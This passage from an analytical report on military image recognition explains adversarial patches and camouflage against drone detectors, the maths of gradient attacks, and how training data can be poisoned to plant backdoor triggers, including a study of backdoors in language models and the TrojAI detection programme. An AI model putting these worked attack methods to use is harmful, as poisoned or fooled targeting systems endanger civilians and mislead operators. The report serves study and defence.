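Russia has not explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that with tyres on the wings, many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone argued that the tyres were meant to stop missiles with infrared seekers from matching the aircraft to a stored image. Around the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine had received Storm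 Shadow and SCALP missiles and was reportedly using a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile, all of which use infrared imaging to find their targets. Some observers had instead suggested that the tyres were physical protection against drones. Russia also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, and The War Zone had earlier noticed new paint on Black Sea Fleet warships that appeared to break up their outlines in infrared.

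Moore's remark supports this account of the tyres' purpose but does not show that they worked. She was describing a general weakness of computer vision, and a missile that matches stored images works differently from a neural network trained on thousands of examples. Later bomber losses don't show whether the tyres worked either. Ukrainian drones destroyed at least four Tu-22M bombers at Belaya air base on 1 June 2025, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*. But operators flew those drones remotely by video, and a person can recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

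In a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers spent six days training a detector on a squad of Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day the Marines tried to reach the sensor without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes the trial in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) retells his account.

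The detector's training data showed people walking but not somersaulting. Researchers call such a mismatch between training data and later conditions distributional shift. The trial was small, and Scharre warned that it did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. A model trained on more varied images of people would probably have detected some of the Marines. But the Marines found the gap in only a day, without any knowledge of the software.

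### How small changes add up

The Marines found their tricks by guesswork. To make an adversarial input, someone instead calculates which changes to an image will move a model's score the most.

The simplest recognition model is linear. It multiplies the brightness *x* of each pixel by a weight *w* learned in training, and adds up the results to get a score *s*:

*s* = **w·x** = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

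If the model is looking for tanks, a positive weight means that brightness at that pixel counts as evidence of a tank, and a negative weight means that it counts against one. Suppose an opponent may change each pixel by no more than a small amount ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the opponent darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

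Δ*s* = ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*|)

For an image of 10,000 pixels, with an average weight of 0.01 (ignoring signs) and ε = 0.01, the weights add up to 100, so the score moves by 1.0. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), each pixel changes by less than three of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image, which a person would hardly notice.

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ), is a common way to turn such a score, *s*, into a confidence between 0 and 1. A tank with a confidence of 0.93 has a score of about 2.59. Lowering the score by 1.0 reduces the confidence to 0.83, and the tank no longer passes a threshold of 0.9.

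Random noise of the same strength has far less effect, because it raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others. If all the weights have a size of 0.01, the typical shift from random noise is 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of the shift from the calculated pattern. This helps explain why the model in Kwik's example copes with a snowstorm but fails because of a bumper sticker.

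*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this argument and extended it to neural networks. The gradient of a network's error shows how a small change in each pixel would affect that error, so it can take the place of a single list of weights from pixels to score, which a network lacks. The "fast gradient sign method" changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. It made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were large (ε = 0.25), although people could still read the digits. In one published example, ε = 0.007 was enough to change a larger network's classification of a photograph.

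The linear argument is only part of the explanation for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves linearly near an image. The original and altered images lay in different linear regions, and the network's response bent more often between them than in a random direction. The method still finds images that fool networks.

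### From altered files to printed objects

Changing every pixel by a tiny amount requires access to the image file or the camera's output. An opponent with that much access to a weapon's computer has better options than adjusting pixels. Everyone else has to change something physical, such as the paint on a vehicle, and can't control how the camera will record it. Angle, distance, light and the printer's colours all alter the pattern before it reaches the model.

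The usual answer is to calculate a pattern that works on average under many conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their version Expectation Over Transformation. Their program searched for a surface pattern *x′* that maximises

E[log *P*(target label | *t*(*x′*))] − λ × E[visible difference from the original]

Here *t* is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, E is the average over many such transformations, and λ sets how much the search penalises visible changes. The program tries the pattern in a batch of simulated views, adjusts it to raise the average, and repeats.

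Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make an image classifier label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82, something else wrong in 16 and "turtle" in two. A baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59% of photographs. The turtle has become the standard example in legal writing on the subject, but it dates from 2017. The researchers also had full access to the classifier, which only had to label an object already in the picture, while a weapon must first find the object in a larger scene.

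Most later work on physical patterns therefore targets detectors, which both locate and label objects. A patch can cover a small part of the scene and change that part as much as the designer likes, so people can usually see it easily. Most patterns are meant to hide something, but they can also make a detector report an object that isn't there or apply a chosen label, such as "civilian".

### What the opponent has to know

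The calculations above require the model's weights, and researchers call an attack that uses them a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the opponent has no access to the model and designs the pattern on a substitute, hoping it will also fool the real one.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. They used the fast gradient sign method, at five levels of knowledge, to attack a small network that sorted simple images into ten classes with 73% accuracy.

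| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so even the least informed attack ruined the model's accuracy. Blurring the attacker's own training images as well, to simulate a different sensor, raised the model's accuracy only to 20%. But these were digital attacks on a simplified problem, and the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the real one.

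Patterns transfer much less evenly between modern detectors. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage clothing to hide people from drones and tested it digitally on eight detectors. Patterns calculated on a detector called Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from that detector in 93% of cases and from two other detectors in 96%. The rate fell to 56% on YOLOv9 and 40% on YOLOv3, two members of a popular family of fast detectors. Patterns calculated on YOLOv8 hid the wearer from that detector in 67% of cases, but from YOLOv9 in just 14%. An opponent therefore can't assume that a pattern will work even on the next version of the detector it was designed for.

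Black-box attacks still seem to be improving. The older patterns that Yan and colleagues used for comparison mostly did worse than their own against the same unseen detectors, and one almost never worked on YOLOv9. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also reports that its vehicle patterns transferred to unseen detectors, but its physical test was limited to smartphone photographs of scale models with the camouflage projected onto them.

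On a battlefield, an opponent may soon obtain a weapon's image-recognition model by recovering it from a unit that failed to explode or left enough wreckage. If Ukrainian experts recovered the network's weights from the unencrypted module of the Zaporizhzhia drone, they could design a pattern with full knowledge of that version and test it on the original hardware. Kwik notes that developers often adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch, so if the original model is public, it might also be a good substitute for the weapon's own.

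### Distance, angle and weather

In recent tests, patches fooled image recognition often under some conditions and much less often under others. Distance matters most, because a patch covers fewer pixels as the camera moves away. At twice the distance, a patch must be twice as wide and twice as tall to cover the same number of pixels.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 printed patches with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres. They measured average precision, a score that combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The score rose from about 60% at 3 metres to 85% at 9 metres, so the patches had lost most of their effect by that distance. They also worked less well in brighter light.

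A thermal camera records heat, so printed colours may have little effect on it. Early designs used light bulbs or heating films, but *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that these need a power supply and careful control. Later designs mostly use insulation to make parts of a person or vehicle appear cooler. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing with patches of aerogel, a very light insulator, which was tested against YOLOv9 from all sides at 1 to 12 metres. Its effect dropped quickly beyond 8 metres, where the pattern became too small.

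Another thermal design had the opposite problem and worked less well at close range. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) calculated the outline of a shape for a person to wear, then tested it by filming the wearer walking toward the camera. The shape was highly effective between 45 and 25 metres but weaker between 25 and 15, because the detector could pick up more detail of the body. An attacking drone crosses all these distances, so a pattern tuned to one range may hide a soldier while the drone searches but not as it approaches, or the other way round.

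*AdvDyn* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 95.59% for a thermal patch, including distant scenes and extreme side views, though this was on the team's own images. Larger patches and stronger thermal contrast worked better. Patch size is limited on vehicles. *CDUPatch* (2025) used a patch about 1.2 metres square, roughly 30% of the vehicle's visible area, to avoid covering the windows. The patch gave consistent results only when the camera stayed within about 50 degrees of it.

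Where a patch is placed also affects how well it fools an overhead camera. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the strips cut the detector's confidence that an object was present by 86%, against 73% for the roof patch. In physical tests from about 40 metres up, the roof patch did better, leaving 20–34% of the original confidence, against 43–75% for the strips. Small errors in placement or changes of viewpoint can make the strips less effective, while a roof patch moves with the car. The roof patch was less reliable in a car park filmed from 60 metres, where it left between 21% and 75% of the confidence, depending on the car and the light. Woo and Lee credit these physical figures to a 2022 study.

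In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the detector's average precision was 56% on the untouched images. A roof patch with a random pattern cut this to 20%, and one with a calculated pattern cut it to 6%. By this measure, about 70% of the drop came from covering part of the roof with something unfamiliar, although Woo and Lee attribute it mainly to the calculated pattern. This suggests that improvised covers, such as tyres, might also make detection less reliable.

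Simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light reduced the calculated patches' effect only a little. They affected the detector more, lowering its average precision on cars without patches from 56% to 34%. Woo and Lee conclude that including such weather in the calculation makes patches less effective. This is true by their main measure, the drop in the detector's confidence, but the weather-trained patches lowered its average precision more in every comparison. Tests in real rain or fog would be more informative than either result.

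### Would patterns work in the field?

The RAND study is the most direct test of whether printed patches can hide a real vehicle from a drone, and it found that they mostly cannot. The researchers attached patches to a Jeep in the high desert and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They assumed an enemy with every advantage, including full knowledge of the three detectors. The patches had cut detection to nearly zero in digital tests. On the real Jeep, they confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

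Zhang and colleagues at RAND conclude from this that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field, which is feasible only for targets that stay put. They add that even a patch with a 99% success rate would fail to hide a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough for good software to track it. The arithmetic assumes 30 frames per second and, less plausibly, that each frame is an independent chance of detection. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

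Simpler methods may work as well. In a related RAND test on voice recognition, a calculated attack reduced the share of speakers identified from 82% to 70%, while lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that academic attacks on models may fail in real situations, and that breaking into the system is often more practical for anyone who has access.

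The Jeep experiment modelled surveillance, whereas a small attack drone flies up to its target and will come within range of the pattern, though this may happen too late to matter. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers the last 30 metres in about a second, and by then it has usually locked on. A pattern that works only at close range would have to break the lock, which is a different task from preventing detection.

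Since 2022, researchers have weakened some of RAND's other objections. RAND argued that patterns affect only one kind of sensor, so combining sensors would defeat them. CDUPatch used a single patch against both visible and infrared detectors, which works because differently coloured areas also differ in temperature. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing that evaded detectors that combine the two kinds of image. It worked from all sides and at distances from 2.5 to 20 metres, whereas some earlier designs worked only from the front and at 3 to 6 metres. These designs don't address the combination RAND had in mind, which was cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals, but many cheap drones carry only cameras.

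Designers are also getting better at allowing for changing views. Yan and colleagues calculated their patterns on simulated bodies in many poses and at several sizes. Without the variation in size, the success rate in digital tests fell from 93% to 59%. They also matched the colours to military schemes such as jungle green, to make the clothing less conspicuous to people. But their simulated camera pointed down at angles of only 2 to 18 degrees, and a drone's camera often points down much more steeply.

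None of these experiments involved a weapon. Many used YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and almost all took place within 60 metres. They make it plausible that an army could hide soldiers or vehicles from a known model at short range for a while, but give little reason to expect a pattern that works against unknown weapons at every distance. Armies are visibly using plain disguise, which has fewer requirements.

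The RAND study also left out false positives, partly because of limited time and its sponsor's preference, and most newer tests likewise measure how well patterns hide objects. Much less is therefore known about how easily a pattern could draw a weapon toward a particular building, although this use is more dangerous for civilians.

### Training, patch detection and faster updates

The oldest defence is adversarial training, which adds altered images with the correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce their network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise to the training images instead left the error near 90%. This is consistent with the formula, because random changes rarely line up with the weights. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered image, its confidence still averaged 81%, so a high confidence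 threshold would not have filtered out all the errors.

Other defences look for the patch and remove it before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 of these on 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. Without a defence, the patches reduced the detectors' average precision to 31%. The best defence, NutNet, raised this to 77%, and two others scored within one percentage point of NutNet.

These defenses have practical drawbacks. PAD, one such method, took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a drone in flight. NutNet took about 71 milliseconds, which is still too slow to process every frame from a camera that delivers a new image every 40 milliseconds (25 frames per second). In physical tests, PAD also mistook people for patches and erased them from the image. In a weapon, this error would conceal a soldier who had made no effort to hide, or a civilian whose presence should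 have stopped the strike.

Patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog, are harder to remove. Several defences barely improved detection against two natural-looking types. But these patches also do less harm. Undefended detectors scored 71–73% against them, compared with 34–44% against three garish ones, so an opponent has to give up some strength for concealment.

Zheng and colleagues found that an attacker who understood a defence could often design a patch to get past it. PAD held up comparatively well because its complexity makes it hard to calculate a patch that defeats it. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but only for a limited number and size of patches. The two such defences in the benchmark scored below 72%, while the best of the others reached 86–87%.

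Training on more varied patches improved results by an average of 15 percentage points, though the benefit did not always extend to unfamiliar designs. Against one patch absent from the training data, retraining raised the detector's precision from 4% to 71% with one defence, but only from 18% to 22% with another.

A weapon's designers can also make patterns less effective without having to detect them. RAND recommends running the detector at several magnifications, because a pattern rarely works at all of them. Woo and Lee suggest checking for objects that appear and vanish between frames. Keeping spare models in reserve, in case the enemy obtains the one in use, did badly in the RAND tests. Splitting the training data among three models made each of them weaker, and their accuracy under a black-box attack was 10–12%, against 18% for a single model trained on everything. Simple voting among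 sensors can also fail. RAND's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly.

How long a trick keeps working depends largely on how quickly the side using the recognition system can respond. RAND simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, which reduced a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on data that included the reflectors brought it back to 56%. Moore drew the same lesson from the tyres. If soldiers can label new images and retrain the model at once, the trick soon stops working, but if that takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

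RAND estimates that a software update can reach the field within hours, but noticing that one is needed depends heavily on luck and spot checks. Autonomous weapons make the need harder to notice. A drone with no radio link, like the Molniya, can't send back pictures of the target it missed or the decoy it struck, so its owners may keep launching the same model without learning that it fails. They can collect new images by other means, but the opponent may have staged some of those too.

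## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning creates a weakness in a model during training. The interfering side alters some of the examples the model learns from, and every weapon that uses the model then has the same fault. Adversarial patterns instead exploit weaknesses that arise without tampering, and designing them requires no access to the model's training.

### How altered examples change a model

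Training starts with a set of images and a label for each, such as "tank" or "civilian lorry". The training software runs an image through the model, compares the output with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until it can't reduce the total error across all the images any further. The procedure doesn't check whether the labels are true. If enough pictures of tanks are labelled "lorry", minimising the error produces a model that classifies those tanks as lorries.

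A linear model shows why a small number of false examples can be enough. Suppose that one of its inputs, *x*ₜ, is 1 if the picture contains an orange square and 0 if it doesn't. Let *y* be the label (1 for a tank, 0 for anything else) and *p* the model's confidence that it is looking at a tank. With a common training method, one image changes the weight of the square by

Δ*w*ₜ = −η × (*p* − *y*) × *x*ₜ

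where η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. For a picture without the square, *x*ₜ is 0 and the weight doesn't move. A million honest pictures without the square therefore do nothing to correct what a few false ones have taught.

Suppose a tank scores 0.93, η is 0.1, and correctly labelled pictures keep all the other weights constant. Each picture of such a tank with an orange square and the label "lorry" makes the square's weight more negative. After 5 of these pictures, a tank with the square scores below 0.9, and after 35 it scores below 0.5. A tank without the square still scores 0.93. Real networks use the same weights for many patterns at once, so correctly labelled pictures can weaken the false association, and these exact numbers don't apply.

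### General damage, one chosen error, or a backdoor

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make the model worse at everything. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) tested this with radar images from MSTAR, a US military dataset of ground vehicles. The researchers left the vehicle at the centre of each image unchanged but added different background noise for each type of vehicle. The resulting classifier relied partly on the noise. It identified 99.86% of test images that contained the same noise, so a buyer who drew the test images from the same poisoned source would have thought it nearly perfect. It identified only 82.18% of the original images.

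An attacker may also want the model to make one chosen error, such as classifying every tank as a lorry. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe earlier work in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the training data made a model get one class wrong 99% of the time. They point out that any test on clean data would reveal this. A military that ran such a test would see that its weapon couldn't recognise tanks and would not use it.

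A backdoor avoids this problem because the error appears only when a trigger is present. *BadNets* introduced the idea for image recognition. Its street-sign model read stop signs as speed limits if they carried a special sticker, and a backdoor triggered by something as simple as a yellow Post-it note lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%. When the researchers retrained the model to read Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. Kwik compares a backdoored weapon to soldiers secretly trained to rush into any room with a red carpet, which their commander cannot notice until they reach such a room.

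### A backdoor in a vehicle classifier, step by step

Suppose the fielding side has 10,000 labelled pictures of vehicles, and the interfering side wants its tanks to pass as civilian lorries.

The attacker first chooses a trigger, such as an orange square on a tank's turret. The trigger should be easy to make and rare in ordinary scenes. If orange squares were common, correctly labelled pictures of tanks with squares would counteract the mislabelled ones.

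The interfering side then gets 100 false pictures into the training set, 1% of the total. Each shows a tank with an orange square and is labelled "civilian lorry". The square's size, angle and position vary because a drone's camera will not always record it the same way. The interfering side may also add correctly labelled pictures of other vehicles with the square, so that the square changes the model's output only for tanks.

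The side fielding the weapon trains the model and tests it on 1,000 clean pictures. A model trained on unpoisoned data would get 950 right and this one gets 948, a difference that nobody would investigate. If the test pictures instead come from the same source as the poisoned training pictures, about ten of them show a marked tank labelled "civilian lorry". The model gives that answer, and the test counts it as correct.

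In the field, the model behaves as follows (the scores are invented for illustration):

| What the camera records | Score for "tank" | Score for "civilian lorry" | Result at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.93 | 0.04 | Drone attacks |
| Tank with orange square | 0.05 | 0.92 | Drone flies on |
| Lorry with orange square | 0.02 | 0.95 | Drone flies on |

Drones of one type are likely to share a model, as Kwik notes, so the same square would work against the whole fleet.

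This backdoor produces false negatives and puts no lorry in danger. Reversing the labels would produce false positives. If the false pictures showed lorries with orange squares and the label "tank", the drones would attack any lorry with a similar square, even if its owner had painted it on as an advertisement. The choice of trigger therefore matters to civilians. *DETOUR* (2026) used an ordinary mug as the trigger for an object detector, because a mug looks natural in a scene and can set off the backdoor from many angles and distances. But an ordinary object can also appear in a scene by accident. Researchers in TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoors, found a similar problem with language models. Common phrases were less noticeable triggers than random words, but people might use them without meaning to set off the backdoor.

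### How poison could reach a military model

Pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are much harder to find than pictures of dogs. Kwik explains that this scarcity pushes military developers toward shortcuts, such as public datasets, outside labellers and models trained by others. Each shortcut gives outsiders some influence over the result. Even the Pentagon has used gig-economy workers to label data for its drones.

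The best-known study of poisoning public data is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to put up different pictures. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets they examined. The buyer can't change the captions but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

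A weapon's developers are unlikely to train on LAION-400M alone, since it contains few labelled tanks. Such data is more likely to reach a weapon through a base model that a company has trained on web images and the developers then adapt to recognise military vehicles. An attacker can also tamper with the base model directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how security researchers gained access to private models on Hugging Face, a widely used platform, by exploiting weak separation between its customers.

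Armies also collect pictures in the field, where the enemy decides what there is to photograph. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) suggest that an opponent might fix patches to vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to record. A backdoor is harder to plant this way because the opponent does not write the labels, although convincing decoys could mislead the labellers.

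Insiders have the easiest access. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should covertly poison its rivals' military models, possibly in peacetime. He argues that a compromised engineer on the other side would offer the greatest chance of success. He adds that the United States is also vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data.

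### How much poison is enough?

The largest experiment on this question used language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

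The linear example suggests a reason for this. Clean text without the trigger does little to weaken the link between trigger and gibberish, so the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in a related test, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

Results for vision are much less favourable to the attacker. Liezenga and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, assembled 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They put a small patch in the corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". A successful trigger would make the detector classify a civilian car as a military truck, an error that most research on printed patterns does not cover. The table gives their results for the detector YOLOv10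 across nine patch sizes. The F1 score accounts for both missed objects and wrong detections, and a higher score is better.

| Poisoned share of training images | F1 score on clean images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | – |
| 20% | 88–92% | 5–10% |
| 30% | 80–86% | 17–39% |
| 40% | 65–77% | 37–50% |

The poison worked only at shares high enough to damage the model's general accuracy. At those shares, the model was often about as likely to mistake an unmarked vehicle for a military truck as a marked one, so it had probably learned the false labels more than the patch. A tester would notice this general damage, and it is not a backdoor. The fixed number from language models doesn't carry over either. Poisoning 20% of this dataset means up to 290 images, more than the 250 documents that sufficed for Souly and colleagues, yet it achieved very little. The dataset was small,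 though, and the patch sat in a corner of the picture instead of on a vehicle.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) developed a more effective method, but it requires control of the training process as well as the data. They added a penalty to the error that training minimises. This penalty grows steeply when the model confidently recognises an object that carries the trigger, so the model learns to stop recognising it. On a standard set of everyday photographs, marked objects disappeared from the output of three detectors in 97–98% of cases, while accuracy on clean images fell by one to six percentage points.

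The researchers also trained detectors on traffic signs with a digital blue square as the trigger, then tested them on photographs of real signs with a real trigger attached. The detectors missed the signs in 60–85% of cases, depending on the detector. Among attacks that changed only the data, the best result for each detector ranged from 8% to 70%. A backdoor trained with a digital trigger can therefore still work with a physical one, though less effectively.

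Attacks that change an object's label have a further weakness that earlier studies mostly missed, which is that a detector can report the same object under both the false label and the true one. With poisoned data alone, a detector called Faster R-CNN reported 94% of the marked real signs under the false label but still reported 99% of them under the true one. If a weapon did the same with a marked tank, it would report both a lorry and a tank, and if its rule was to attack anything above the threshold for "tank", it would still attack.

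Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is unreliable against object detectors, but their results varied by detector. On YOLOv5, which belongs to the same fast family as the detectors in the TNO experiment, plain poisoning gave 82% of the real signs the false label and left only 22% with the true one, making it more effective than their own method. An opponent who can alter only data might succeed against some detectors, but would have trouble knowing in advance which ones. Someone who supplies the trained model can choose a method that suits it and test the backdoor before delivery.

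### Screening the data

The first defence is to know where the data came from and whether it has changed. Carlini and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers provide a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the ten datasets in their study adopted such checks. The checks also reject pictures that a website has only resized, and they can't detect poison that was already there when the publisher calculated the hashes.

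Software can also look for suspicious pictures. Liezenga and colleagues trained a network to compress ordinary photographs and rebuild them. The network rebuilds unfamiliar things badly, so an area of unusually large error suggests that somebody has added something to the picture. On the military images, their method had an AUROC of 0.941, which means that it rated a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 94% of the time.

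Half of the test pictures were poisoned, but poisoned pictures may be rare in real data. Suppose a screen catches 90% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In the worked example, with 100 poisoned pictures among 10,000, it would flag 90 poisoned pictures and 990 clean ones. The developers would have to inspect all 1,080 or throw away about a tenth of their scarce data, and ten poisoned pictures would remain. Because the method looks for things that seem out of place, it would probably do worse against a mug, or against pictures in which only the label is wrong.

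### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A buyer who receives only a finished model cannot screen its training data. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched TrojAI in 2019, and the programme focused on this problem. Its organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and challenged research teams to identify those. Some triggers made a detector miss an object, while others made it report one that wasn't there.

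The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, without running it on any pictures. This is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different pictures. A clean model should need a large change, so finding a small one that works suggests a backdoor. This method takes much more computing and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, which isn't true of a trigger that tints the whole picture.

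Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful method. Its best scores in the two rounds on object detectors were 0.96 and 0.93, on the same scale Liezenga and colleagues used, where guessing would score 0.5. Its scores for ordinary image classifiers were mostly around 0.9. In one round on language models it reached a perfect 1.00, but the test set had only 12 models.

These scores probably overstate how well the methods would work on a weapon. In each round, the teams had sample models with known backdoors to tune their detectors on, and Reese and colleagues report that the detectors easily became too specialised. Some were extremely sensitive to changes in how the organisers had trained the models. An army that suspects its drone's software usually has only one model, without a labelled set of similar models containing the enemy's backdoors. The teams adapted most of their methods to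 work with less data, but Reese and colleagues say this still needs more research.

Models that nobody has tampered with also cause false alarms, because they too learn shortcuts. A model trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. TrojAI's researchers call such weaknesses "natural Trojans", and an opponent who finds one can exploit it much like a planted trigger. The distinction between natural and planted weaknesses may hardly matter to the side fielding the model before a battle, since it has to fix both, but it matters after a wrong strike to anyone trying to establish who caused it.

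### Removing a backdoor

Discarding a suspect model is safe but expensive, so the later TrojAI rounds tested repairs. The organisers scored them with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

For a model that had no backdoor, only the second factor counts, because the repair can only do harm. In a round on street-sign classifiers, one team compared three repairs:

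| Repair | Trigger still works | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune suspicious weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Reject suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correct the model's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Pruning did the most damage to models that had no backdoor. The two better repairs used a second network trained on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. These two repairs therefore depend on the same kind of sample models as the detectors.

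Rejecting suspicious pictures has another drawback in a weapon. If the backdoor hides marked tanks and the drone refuses to act on any picture with the mark, the tanks are still safe from it, as the interfering side intended, unless the drone can alert a person. Refusing to act does protect lorries when the trigger makes the drone classify them as targets.

Retraining on clean pictures is the simplest repair, but Dunnett and colleagues found that it worked poorly when they had few clean pictures. They retrained their traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the clean training set, and repeated this with ten different random selections. In most configurations, the trigger still made the detectors miss more than 40% of the marked signs. More clean data might work better, but an army with plenty of trustworthy pictures would have had less need of outside data. Reese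 and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because traces may remain after any of the repairs they tried.

### Has anyone poisoned a weapon?

The technical and legal work discussed above contains no confirmed public case of a poisoning attack on a weapon in wartime. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". Scans of public model collections with TrojAI's detectors had found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. Outside war, attackers do use cruder forms of poisoning, such as trying to retrain Gmail's spam filter with misleading messages. Conti's article is evidence of military interest in poisoning but not of its use, and he claims only that poisoning "may statistically increase the likelihood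 of misidentification".

This absence is weaker evidence than it would be for jamming, which anyone with a receiver can detect. A backdoor that nobody has triggered has no visible effect, and one that works may look like an ordinary miss. The side that planted the backdoor would also have good reason to keep it secret, because the side using the weapon could replace the model if it found out.

Investigators who recover a weapon's wreckage may be better able to find out. If they got a complete model from a wreck like the one in Zaporizhzhia, they could search it for triggers as TrojAI's teams did. They might find a pattern that makes the model mistake a lorry for a tank. They would still have to work out whether somebody had planted the weakness or it had arisen by accident in training, and the weights alone would not show who had planted it.

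## Whether disabling a sensor counts as an attack

Jamming a receiver, burning out a camera and corrupting a model can all stop a weapon without an explosion. If IHL classes such an act as an attack, the interfering side must follow most of the rules that protect civilians from bombing; otherwise it has far fewer duties.

Proportionality and the precautions in Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I apply only to attacks. Schmitt (2019) explains in *Wired Warfare 3.0* that many special protections, such as those for medical units, are also worded as bans on attack. If an operation does not qualify as an attack, the parties must still take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects, and Article 48 requires them to direct their operations only against military objectives.

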